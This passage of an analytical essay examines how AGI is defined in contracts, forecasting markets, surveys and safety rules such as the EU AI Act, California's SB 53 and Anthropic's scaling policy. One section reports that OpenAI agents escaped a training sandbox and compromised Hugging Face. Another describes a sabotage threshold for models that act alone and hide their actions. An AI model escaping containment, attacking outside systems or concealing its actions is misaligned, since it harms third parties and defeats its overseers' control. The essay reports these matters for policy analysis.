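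OpenAI would again gain from declaring AGI. A verified declaration would have ended its payments to Microsoft, and under the Amazon deal it would bring in money OpenAI was waiting for. The Amazon condition also fits awkwardly with Altman's statement that OpenAI was no longer making deals that stop at AGI, although a payment that starts at AGI doesn't strictly contradict it.

### What a usable term needs

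Other industries have had similar trouble with large payments that depend on rare events. Reuters gives the example of catastrophe bonds, which pay an insurer after a disaster such as a hurricane. Early versions had unclear conditions. After a 2008 hurricane, one reinsurer and its bondholders fought in court for five years over what the bonds covered. Later bonds used simpler conditions, such as the wind speed at a given place. In biotechnology, a company that buys the maker of an experimental drug often pays part of the price only if the US Food and Drug Administration approves the drug by a certain date.

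Contract conditions such as drug approval work because both sides can observe the event, neither can easily manipulate whether it happens, and a neutral party can settle disputes. A drug company can run better trials, but a regulator decides whether to approve the drug. A good definition of AGI for a contract would need the same features, and the usual definitions have them to very different degrees.

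| AGI arrives when... | Can both sides observe it? | Can one side manipulate it? | Could a neutral judge settle a dispute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A product is released and users find it generally intelligent | The release, yes; the users' opinion, only roughly | Yes, by delaying or hurrying a launch | Easily about the date, not about the intelligence |
| A system passes a capability threshold | Only if the developer gives access | Yes, unless the contract fixes the tests and conditions | Yes, with agreed tests |
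| AI could do a stated share of paid work | Only through tests on samples of work | Yes, by choosing the sample | With difficulty |
| AI does a stated share of paid work | Yes, but years late | Hardly | Yes, with agreed statistics |
| A company announces it | Yes | Completely, by the company | Easily, if the wording is clear |
| A system could earn $100 billion | No | Yes, through forecasts | With great difficulty |
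| A system has earned $100 billion | Yes, in audited accounts | Partly, through spending and bookkeeping | Yes |

No definition does well in every column. The definition based on work that AI already does comes closest, but a company can't usefully tie its rights to an economy-wide change that may take decades and that its competitors may cause. An announcement is easy to observe, but it gives one side all the power, which was Microsoft's complaint about the original arrangement.

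A capability threshold has the most room for improvement. The parties could name an outside tester, agree in advance on the tasks, the harness, the budget and the pass mark, and require OpenAI to provide its best system when asked. They would have to keep the tasks secret so that nobody could train a model on them. If failing the test would protect the developer's income, they would also need a way to detect whether it had deliberately held a system back. Aguilera Briones's requirement that the threshold be fixed before the results are known is especially important here. By contrast, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, want a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and plan to "define what that means" when the time comes, according to The Decoder. That may be fine for a research ambition, but a business partner would be unwise to accept a goal with no agreed definition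 as a condition of payment.

Even a well-designed test can miss what the parties care about. A catastrophe bond might pay an insurer only if the wind reaches 150 miles an hour at one weather station. A storm could flatten a town 30 miles away while the station records 140, and the insurer would get nothing. Insurers accept that risk because it is better than years in court. A contract that relied on a fixed list of tasks could fail in the same way. A system might pass despite being good at little beyond the listed tasks, or fail a few of them and be rejected even though it was transforming the economy.

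In 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft avoided the problem by using dates and dollar limits instead of AGI. These do well in every column of the table and are probably the right choice for sharing revenue. But they don't do what OpenAI wanted from the clause in 2019, which was to keep a partner's commercial rights from covering the most powerful technology. If OpenAI builds such a system in 2028, Microsoft's licence will cover it for another four years, however capable it is.

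## How does the definition change a forecast?

A forecast of when AGI will arrive, like OpenAI's old contract with Microsoft, requires somebody to eventually decide whether it has arrived. Forecasting sites therefore publish resolution criteria, the written rules for settling a question. Two questions with almost the same title can have very different criteria.

In late 2025, The Information published an article collecting several forecasts of when we will reach AGI. Traders on Kalshi and Polymarket, the two biggest prediction markets, gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing AGI in 2026. Traders on Manifold, which uses play money, thought AGI was equally likely to arrive before or after 2036. Ilya Sutskever expected an AI that could learn as well as a person within 5 to 20 years. One person could consistently believe all three forecasts, because the first is about what OpenAI will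 say and Sutskever's is about how a system learns.

### Two lists of tests

The most widely quoted AGI dates come from two questions on Metaculus, a forecasting site that combines probabilities submitted by its users. The first is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020). The second drops the word "weakly" and has harder tests. In both, a single system has to pass every test.

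| Type of test | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a text-only Turing test of the kind that would have won the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose the machine |
| Language and knowledge | Score 90% on Winograd schemas, which test what a pronoun refers to | Average 90% on a large set of exam questions in 57 subjects, with at least 75% in each |
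| Mathematics | Reach the 75th percentile on the SAT maths section, from images of the pages, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams | No separate test |
| Programming | None | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level problems at the first attempt |
| Games | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | None |
| Robotics | None | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions |

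Both questions require a "unified" system. It should be able to explain its answer to a maths problem, for example, or describe what it is doing in a game. This rules out a bundle of specialist programs, but it would probably allow a model with one general harness.

The questions are about a system that somebody has "devised, tested, and publicly announced", so they set a capability threshold and also require somebody to publish the results. Nobody has to sell the system or call it AGI. If a company had a system that could pass every test but didn't announce it, the question would remain unresolved when the forecast date passed.

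On 26 October 2026, the median forecast for weakly general AI was 3 September 2027, with the middle half of the probability between September 2026 and November 2029. The median for general AI was 8 November 2030, with the middle half between March 2028 and October 2036. By early December, the median for general AI had moved to 15 April 2030, according to Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*.

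In October 2025 these two medians were 17 October 2027 for the weakly general question and June 2033 for the general one. Over the following year the general date came forward by about two years and seven months, while the weakly general date moved by only six weeks. Forecasters may have been right about the easier question all along, or its date may no longer depend much on how good AI is.

### Which tests are left?

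Neither question had closed by late October, so Metaculus had not judged any system to have passed either full list. Some of the tests look easy for current models. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had scored 700 out of 800 on SAT maths, and the criterion requires only about 600. The limit on training data is harder to meet, because a model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more than ten SAT exams.

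The Loebner Prize, a yearly Turing test contest, stopped around 2020 without ever awarding its silver medal, so Metaculus has to decide what counts as an equivalent. AI companies also train their assistants to admit to being AI, and have little commercial reason to build one that can pass a two-hour Turing test.

A current model might learn Montezuma's Revenge quickly, but the game isn't turn-based like the ARC-AGI-3 games, and the player has to time jumps over moving enemies. Somebody would also have to run the experiment under the right conditions, and a company has more to gain from newer benchmarks. The forecast for weakly general AI is therefore partly a prediction about whether anyone will run these older tests.

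The forecast range fits this interpretation. A quarter of the probability for weakly general AI fell before 23 September 2026, a month before the date of the forecast. Some forecasters may have thought a good enough system already existed but Metaculus hadn't accepted it yet. Others may have left old forecasts in place.

The general list relies on flawed exam questions. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) found errors in 57% of the virology questions it checked. A system needs 75% in every subject, so one that knew virology perfectly could fail because the answer key is wrong. The programming test should be less of an obstacle, because METR's time horizons for software tasks are now measured in hours. The model car is probably the hardest test on the list for present systems, but one successful demonstration would be enough, so the robot wouldn't need to be cheap or reliable.

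### Do the lists still describe AGI?

The general list is stricter than most capability definitions in that it requires a robot, which neither Google DeepMind's levels nor *A Definition of AGI* does. It is much weaker in other ways, because the only task resembling a long job is learning the instructions for a model car, and a system that forgot everything at the end of each session could pass.

The Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* addresses this problem. Its creator worries that a rigid model that can't create new capabilities for itself could meet the Metaculus criteria. Traders put the chance that the criteria are too weak at 76%, though only a handful of people had traded. The creator will settle the market by deciding whether the system that meets the criteria feels like AGI. That judgment is probably closer to what people mean by AGI than the model-car test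 is, but nobody else can check it.

Read together, related questions on Metaculus can imply that superintelligence will arrive before general AI. In October the median forecast for the time between weakly general AI and superintelligence was 28 months. Adding that to the median date for weakly general AI puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. Medians from different groups of forecasters can't strictly be added, and only 357 people had answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,900 for general AI. Still, superintelligence could quite possibly come first under these definitions, because the general AI question requires a system to assemble a model car, which a superintelligence without a robot couldn't do.

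Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the Metaculus criteria but has shown an expected year of 2036. Part of the difference from Metaculus arises because Manifold's figure is an average, not a median. Suppose there is a 75% chance that general AI arrives in 2030 and a 25% chance that it arrives in 2060. The median is 2030, but the average is halfway through 2037. Anyone comparing AGI dates has to check which statistic each forecast uses, as well as which definition.

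### Markets that depend on an announcement

Some questions on Kalshi and Polymarket use the announcement criterion, so they can be resolved without any testing. A contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 15 cents roughly corresponds to a 15% chance.

According to Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a page in a cryptocurrency app that lists Kalshi's market, the market resolves to Yes "if OpenAI announces that they have attained AGI" by the deadline, and OpenAI is the only source used to check. In April 2026 the market put the chance of such an announcement at 15% before 2027 and 44% before 2030.

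A second Kalshi market covers any company and has much more careful rules, which Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* reproduces. The company has to "explicitly state" that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI. Statements about "AGI-like", "AGI-level", "near-AGI" or "toward AGI" systems don't count. The company also needs coverage from at least two major business news sources, so a small start-up can't settle the market with just a press release. In June 2026 traders put the chance of a qualifying announcement at 64% before 2029 and 73% before 2031.

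These prices are rough, and a difference of a few cents in a thinly traded market doesn't mean much. In figures from Octagon AI for spring 2026, a Yes contract cost 63 cents for an announcement before January 2029 and 62 cents for one before January 2030. The 2030 contract should cost at least as much, because any announcement before 2029 is also before 2030. The Yes and No prices for 2029 also added up to $1.04 rather than $1.

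Polymarket's wording is looser. Its OpenAI market for 2026 pays if the company "or an official representative" announces that it has created an AGI. Official information is the main source, but "a consensus of credible reporting will also be used". ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* grades the clarity of these rules C because they list more than one source without explaining which takes precedence if they conflict. If traders dispute the result, holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote on it.

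An announcement also depends on its consequences for the company. In January 2025 a trader on a similar Manifold market argued that OpenAI wouldn't announce AGI for years because it reportedly had to make $100 billion in profits first. That forecast was about the Microsoft contract and had hardly any bearing on AI. The companies dropped the AGI clause in April 2026, which removed one obstacle to an announcement, but Polymarket's price was still only 12% in early June. A steady price does imply a slightly higher monthly chance as the deadline approaches, since 12% over seven months is more per month than 12% over a full year.

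Another weakness is that the company can decide the result. An employee who knows the launch plans has an advantage over other traders. Kalshi bans people with inside information from trading, and The Information reported that companies were rushing to stop employees from betting on company secrets.

### Did Brockman settle the bets?

Greg Brockman's remarks at the launch of GPT-6 Astra are a good test of these rules, because he said he personally thought OpenAI had reached AGI but then declined to formally declare it.

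| Market | Who has to speak | What they have to say | Would his remarks count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, OpenAI only | OpenAI | That it has attained AGI | Probably not, because he gave a personal view |
| Kalshi, any company | A company, officially | Explicitly, that it has achieved AGI | No |
| Polymarket, 2026 | OpenAI or an official representative | That OpenAI has created an AGI | Arguable, but probably not |
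| Manifold, 2025 | OpenAI or a top executive | That OpenAI has achieved AGI | Probably, if he had said it in 2025 |

Kalshi's rule requires an explicit statement that the company has achieved AGI. "Welcome to the AGI era" isn't on Kalshi's list of excluded phrases, but it still wouldn't count because it doesn't say that. Jensen Huang's "AGI has arrived" doesn't count either, since he didn't claim that Nvidia had built AGI.

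Polymarket is the closest case. Brockman is surely an official representative, since he is OpenAI's president and was speaking at its press briefing. But "I do think we're there" is an opinion. Siegler quotes a report in which Brockman first called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", and Brockman told Stratechery that the model that crossed most people's threshold might be Astra or one of its neighbours. It would be strange for him to announce that OpenAI had created AGI without being sure which model it was.

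Press coverage doesn't provide a clear consensus of credible reporting either. The Next Web summarised Brockman as saying that Astra "qualifies as AGI", while according to the page title of Fried's report, OpenAI "says it may represent AGI".

A 2025 Polymarket market had the same rule, and while it was running, Sam Altman reportedly said on a podcast that "we built AGI". The last trades shown in Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2025* still valued a No contract at 99.9 cents, so traders evidently didn't expect a casual remark to count as an announcement. Metaculus had a similar question about whether OpenAI would claim, within 30 days of GPT-5's release, that the model was AGI, and it resolved No.

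The wording in Manifold's *Will OpenAI claim that it has achieved AGI in 2025?* would give a different result. A claim by "a top OpenAI executive" is enough, and the rule names Brockman. Two people who agreed on what Brockman said and what Astra could do could still have won or lost money depending on which site they used.

### One belief and three forecasts

An invented example shows how much the definition can change a forecast. Suppose everyone gives a company a 50% chance of building a system that passes an agreed capability test by the end of 2030. If it succeeds, it has a 70% chance of also releasing the system as a product by then. If it releases the product, it has a 40% chance of announcing AGI. The company won't announce AGI without releasing the system.

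If the company doesn't build such a system, there is a 10% chance that it will announce AGI anyway, perhaps because it needs investors or uses a lower standard.

The chance of the capability is 50%, and the chance of a product that has it is 0.5 × 0.7, or 35%. An announcement can come about in two ways:

- The system exists, the company releases it and then announces AGI: 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 14%
- The system doesn't exist, but the company announces AGI anyway: 0.5 × 0.1 = 5%

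The chance of an announcement is therefore 19%. Three forecasters could put the chance of "AGI by 2030" at 50%, 35% and 19% without disagreeing about what will happen, because each defines AGI differently.

Changing one assumption at a time shows what an announcement market responds to.

| Assumption changed | Capability | Product | Announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 35% | 19% |
| The capability is 80% likely | 80% | 56% | 24% |
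| The company is twice as willing to announce a real success (80%) | 50% | 35% | 33% |
| The company is four times as willing to announce without one (40%) | 50% | 35% | 34% |

A big increase in confidence about the technology raises the chance of an announcement by only about five percentage points, while a change in the company's attitude to publicity raises it by 14 or 15, even though the technology is the same. So a jump in the price of an announcement contract could be due to either a research breakthrough or a change in how the company handles publicity.

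An announcement would also be weaker evidence of the capability in some of these cases. With the original numbers, 14 of every 19 announcements (74%) would be about a system that had the capability. With the company in the last row, it would be 14 of every 34 (41%).

Announcement markets are a poor way to find out what AI will be able to do, but they are still useful. An investor may care a good deal about what OpenAI will say, and these markets are much easier to settle than markets that depend on a two-hour Turing test.

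### A gap of 69 years

Even questions about capability alone can produce very different dates. The best-known example is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), a survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts about AI. In late 2023, the group surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal.

The survey defined "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave this an even chance by 2047. A separate question covered "full automation of labor", the point when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, which had an even chance only by 2116.

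The second date should not be 69 years after the first. A dentist's job consists of tasks such as examining teeth, drilling and reassuring nervous patients. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply, they could presumably do the whole job. Slow adoption can't explain the gap either, at least for people who followed the instructions in both questions to think about feasibility and ignore adoption.

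Grace and colleagues didn't know the cause, but they noted some differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations also had people consider several particular jobs before giving a date for all of them. Thinking about how a machine would do a surgeon's work may make full automation seem further away than thinking about "tasks" in general. If so, much of the gap comes from how people respond to the wording.

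The answers also changed quickly. A similar survey in 2022 had produced 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations, so the two dates became 13 and 48 years earlier in about a year. All of these researchers answered before the systems of 2026 existed, so their dates are now mainly of historical interest. The gap between their answers to the two questions is still a useful warning, because the respondents were experts and the definitions were unusually careful.

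### In the laboratory or in the field?

Steve Newman, a software developer who co-created what became Google Docs, thinks forecasters often don't specify which stage of AGI's arrival they mean. His 2023 Second Thoughts essay, *When We Forecast AGI, Do We Mean In The Lab*, was prompted by a paper that put the chance of "transformative AGI" by 2043 at less than 1%. The paper required human-level AI, with robot bodies, to be available in large numbers for less than $25 an hour, so its estimate conflicts less with Metaculus's date of 2030 than it first appears. Newman asks whether we "have AGI" when a single system without a body takes up a whole data centre, or only when a factory can order 1,000 affordable robot workers for Monday morning.

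His main point is that a system has to improve in several separate ways between those two stages. For example, it has to become cheaper, and there have to be enough chips to run many copies. It may also have to work with less supervision and go through more safety testing and some training on the job. Customers and regulators then have to accept it. A system could be far along in one of these ways and barely started in another, so a single date leaves out most of what a planner needs to know.

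Newman estimated that the price of running AI at a given level of capability was falling by a factor of ten about every two years, as chips and algorithms improved. At that rate, a system that cost $1,000 an hour, too much for most employers, would cost $100 after two years, $10 after four, and $1 after six, when it would be cheaper than almost any worker. On those figures, a forecaster who expects AGI in the laboratory in 2030 should expect it to be cheap in 2036, with the same assumptions about research progress.

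The date that matters depends on why someone wants the forecast. Newman points out that a few expert-level systems in one laboratory might be enough to help design a biological weapon, though the systems would also need to understand how to make and spread it. Large changes to the economy would require millions of copies, probably with robotic bodies. So a health ministry and a pension fund could both ask when AGI will arrive and need answers many years apart.

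He expected the whole process to take years and probably decades. That estimate may be too long for work done on a computer. His example starts with an expensive prototype that nobody uses, but AI companies now release new models in products that already have customers, so some of the distribution is already in place. His estimate is easier to defend for robots and for work such as medicine, where a hospital may need years to test a system and change its procedures.

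### What a good question should specify

Newman's list is a good start for anyone writing a forecasting question, and the trouble with the Metaculus tests and the announcement markets suggests some additions. Here is one possible question:

*By 31 December 2029, will an independent tester report that a single AI system completed at least 80% of 200 secret remote jobs to a standard that paying clients would accept, with no human help and at a lower cost than hiring a person for each job?*

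This wording covers the tasks, the pass mark, the amount of supervision and the price. It limits the question to remote work, which prevents later disputes about physical tasks such as building a model car. The full criteria would also have to state that the system must use the same harness for every job, whether it may keep notes between jobs, and whether an unreleased system counts. If unreleased systems count, the question is about capability in the laboratory, and the tester will need the developer's permission to examine the system.

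The criteria should name the tester and explain who decides if two sources disagree, which Polymarket's rules don't do. They also need a plan for a test that proves faulty or is discontinued, as the Loebner Prize was. The simplest plan is to let a named group of judges replace it with an equally hard test. This gives the judges some discretion, but traders would know about it before betting.

The question's rules also need to cover the case where nobody runs the test. If the question then resolves No, the forecast will combine the chance that AI can do the work with the chance that somebody pays for the experiment, as the forecast for the weakly general question seems to do now. Cancelling the question and returning everyone's money would avoid this, because the price would then reflect how well the AI is likely to do if someone tests it.

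No single question can cover the release, the announcement and the economic effects as well, so a forecasting site could ask about each separately, with the same deadline and the same definition of the system. It could also ask how likely the company is to announce AGI if no system has passed the test. Knowing that probability, which was 10% in the invented example, would give a forecaster a much better idea of how seriously to take an announcement.

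## What should trigger safety rules: a release, a capability or an economic effect?

A safety rule with a badly chosen trigger can take effect after the harm has happened. No duty in the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act depends on whether a system is AGI, and no other law in force seems to use the term that way. A US defence law of December 2025 mentions AGI, but only as something for a Pentagon committee to study. Existing rules depend instead on when a company sells a model, how much computing power it used to train the model, how much money it makes, or which dangerous things the model can do.

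### Rules that start with a release

The EU AI Act became law in 2024. It covers "general-purpose AI models", which show significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The bar is far lower than AGI, though the wording is close to a definition of it. The European Commission's guidelines use a rough test of 10^23 training operations (single additions or multiplications) for models that can generate language, images or video. Training OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, took about three times as many.

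A company's main duties begin when it places a model on the EU market, which means supplying it there for the first time as part of its business, even free of charge. The company has to document the model, explain its abilities and limits to firms that build on it, and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of the most capable models also have to test them for serious risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking these rules.

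The Act mostly doesn't cover internal deployment, though the boundary is blurry. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A recital, an introductory paragraph that helps courts interpret the law, adds that the duties shouldn't apply to a company's own model if it is used only for internal processes. This holds only if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.

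An unreleased model that only runs experiments for its developer would therefore probably fall outside the Act, but one that screened the developer's job applicants probably wouldn't. The outcome is less clear if an unreleased model writes most of the code for a released one. The recital also states that the obligations should always apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable group, so a court could reasonably rule either way.

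### The case for waiting until release

A release is a good trigger partly because nobody has to argue about whether it has happened. A regulator with a small staff can check a launch date in a minute, while judging what an unreleased model can do may take months of work inside the company.

A release also gives the regulator some power. The EU can't easily send inspectors into a laboratory in San Francisco, but it can require companies to follow its rules if they want to sell to 450 million Europeans.

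Release is also when most people first face any risk. Before that, a model's users are employees whom the company can train, watch and dismiss, but afterwards they include fraudsters, teenagers and people seeking medical advice. Many of the harms that worry lawmakers can't happen on a large scale until the public has access, so release is an early enough trigger for rules against those harms. If the company publishes the model's weights for anyone to download, release is also the last chance to act, because nobody can recall the copies.

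Testing at release also has a practical advantage, because the tester sees what customers will get. The released version of GPT-6 Astra refuses some requests that the underlying model could carry out. A test three months earlier would have measured a different version, and the developer might have changed that version again the following week.

Finally, a rule that starts at release leaves researchers free to experiment. A car maker can crash as many prototypes as it likes on its own track, and society benefits. If developers needed permission for every risky experiment, they would run fewer of them, including experiments meant to make AI safer.

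### What a release-based rule misses

The comparison with cars works only if an unreleased system can't harm anyone outside the lab. A laboratory that stores smallpox has to follow safety rules even if it never sells the virus, because the virus could escape.

In August 2026, OpenAI agents left their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI then paused part of its work on its most capable models. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) attributes the pause to an agent's escape from a training sandbox, an isolated area where a model practises. The agents harmed an outside organisation without any customer's involvement, so a safety duty that began at release would have begun too late.

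A rule based on release also gives a company a reason to keep its best model to itself and use it for AI research.

According to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Anthropic has adopted a rule that it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January, mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits what its developers intend. The 14-day wait begins when a model is ready for internal use, whether or not the public hears of it. But outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic waits unless somebody inside can check.

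### Computing power and company size

Computing power is the earliest trigger in use. A company has to plan a big training run in advance, so before the model can do anything, the company knows roughly how much computing power the run will need.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The company has to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that number, or of learning that it will. It can argue that its model isn't capable enough to pose systemic risk. The Commission can also add models below the threshold, considering factors such as whether they have at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

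California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, and counts later rounds of training too. The heavier duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Those companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the state summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks they find in internal use of their models. SB 53 therefore covers internal use, which the EU Act mostly doesn't. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments, it uses the same two thresholds as SB 53, but it requires companies to report a serious incident within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days.

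The revenue test sensibly spares universities and start-ups, but revenue doesn't measure danger. Safe Superintelligence planned to sell nothing until it had built superintelligence, so it could succeed without ever reaching $500 million in revenue.

A more serious problem with computing-power thresholds is that they can miss advanced models. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 operations to train, and in many cases far less. These included models that advanced the frontier, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet 机器之心. McCandlish seems to have meant single training runs, so California's broader way of counting might still put some of these models over the threshold. Any that remain below it aren't "frontier models" under California law,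 and some of the law's duties don't apply to them.

The problem is likely to grow. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a dangerous ability that takes 10^26 operations to develop today will take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, and will fall below the EU's threshold shortly afterwards. Lawmakers can lower the thresholds, but then the rules will also cover many harmless models. Computing power is a poor way to decide which models are dangerous, though it is still a decent way to decide which companies a regulator should be talking to.

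### Dangerous abilities instead of AGI

The leading companies' own safety policies try to name the danger directly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, has these four thresholds:

- **Known chemical or biological weapons.** The AI could significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage.
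- **New chemical or biological weapons.** The AI could replace one of the few hundred specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.
- **Sabotage.** People rely heavily on AI systems that have access to sensitive assets and enough skill at acting alone and hiding their actions that they could plausibly make a later catastrophe much more likely.
- **Automated research.** The AI could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields such as weapons, energy, robotics or AI itself.

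None of these thresholds requires general intelligence. A model could cross the first and still be very bad at bookkeeping, while a model that did most office jobs well might cross none of them. Each threshold also suggests different safeguards. For weapons, Anthropic filters user requests and protects the model's weights from theft, but these measures would do little against sabotage by the model itself.

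The sabotage threshold depends on how people use AI as well as on what it can do. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside major AI companies, where a model might influence the training of its successors or the evidence about their safety. A company could cross it by giving an existing model more access.

A threshold matters only if something happens when a model reaches it, and here Anthropic's policy is weaker than it may look. The policy lists what Anthropic plans to do separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry list is stricter, and Anthropic states that it can't commit to following it alone. It argues that if one careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. This is a real problem, but the argument also serves the interests of any company that would rather not stop.

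### How Anthropic defines automated research

For now, Anthropic applies the fourth threshold only to AI research. One of the two ways a model can reach it is by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. This criterion is a threshold for economic substitution at a single employer.

Or the pace of AI progress could show "dramatic acceleration". For this, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and twice the fastest rate it has seen without much help from AI over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the change, and the trend must be likely to lead to still faster progress.

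Doubling progress means fitting two years of progress into one, not doubling how much researchers get done. In the policy's example, computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so "effective" computing power grows ninefold. With twice that progress, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. Anthropic (2026) changed the wording in April because readers could take it either way, and bottlenecks mean that progress and researchers' output can differ a good deal.

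Anthropic also used to have a lower threshold, for AI that could do the work of an entry-level researcher. In February it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached it, but admitted that ruling it out was getting harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later it rewrote the whole policy. The current policy has no lower threshold of this kind, although Anthropic concedes in it that adding earlier or easier tests might be sensible.

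### Why Anthropic said it had crossed the line

Outside reviewers had doubted Anthropic's judgment on this threshold for months. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too crude to reveal much.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic was less certain in a private version of the same report. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. It suggested that "roughly two" would have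 been more informative than "less than two", which seems right.

METR then spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, and published its findings on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It also found that AI working on its own couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

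A threshold of two falls in the middle of that interval, so the measurement can't show whether Anthropic had crossed it. It would have shown fairly clearly that Anthropic had crossed a threshold of 1.4 but not one of 3. The result also concerns benchmarks with well-specified answers, and METR doesn't know how well those benchmarks track broader ability.

Five days later, Anthropic declared the threshold met in an amended S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. It based the decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The words "or expect" in the policy allow this, and they are probably the most useful words in the definition, because a company that waited to observe a full year of doubled progress would recognize the threshold a year late.

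They also leave a lot to the company's discretion, since nobody can check an expectation. Anthropic used that discretion to declare the threshold met, which is reassuring, but crossing it doesn't oblige the company to stop training or selling anything. It triggers plans for better security, for logging and analysing everything important in the development of its models, and for regular checks on their behaviour, along with a risk report that at least one outsider reviews. A company about to sell shares may also not mind telling investors that its progress is speeding up. The test of the policy would be whether the company declares a threshold met when doing so would place a heavy burden on it.

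Outside review helped, but redactions limited it. Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it splits its computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion. It has since offered to publish figures on this itself, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and wants embedded evaluators to monitor them. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, a risk that a government inspector with a legal right of entry wouldn't face.

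### A promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI made a promise that did depend on AGI. The Charter warned of a race with no time for safety precautions, so OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

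The promise was unusual for a company, and its trigger was early because it depended on a forecast. But the Charter doesn't specify whose forecast counts, who decides whether a rival is safety-conscious, or what happens if two companies are equally close. AGI may be a decade away by a strict definition, but it has already arrived by Greg Brockman's definition. If he is right that OpenAI reached it with Astra, no other project can now come close before OpenAI does, so the promise has lapsed without OpenAI having to act on it.

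It isn't clear whether the promise still stands. OpenAI doesn't seem to have formally withdrawn it, but Sam Altman's 2026 statement of principles, which emphasizes wide access, is probably a better guide to the company's current thinking.

Nobody outside OpenAI has an obvious right to invoke the promise either. A rival can't sue over it, because it was never part of a contract with that rival. A state attorney general, who supervises charities, might argue that the promise binds the non-profit that controls OpenAI, but that would be a novel case. If OpenAI wanted to keep the promise, its lawyers would have to consider competition law, because competition authorities try to prevent agreements between two leading companies that one of them will stop competing.

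### Limits on superintelligence

On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman made a more general proposal to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit, and the first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

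Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which they call their "closest approximation of model IQ". Their proposal involves neither AGI nor a product launch. Their chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued for using perplexity a week earlier.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The tester notes the probability p that it gave to the token that actually came next, and averages over all N tokens in the passage:

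loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

perplexity = e^loss

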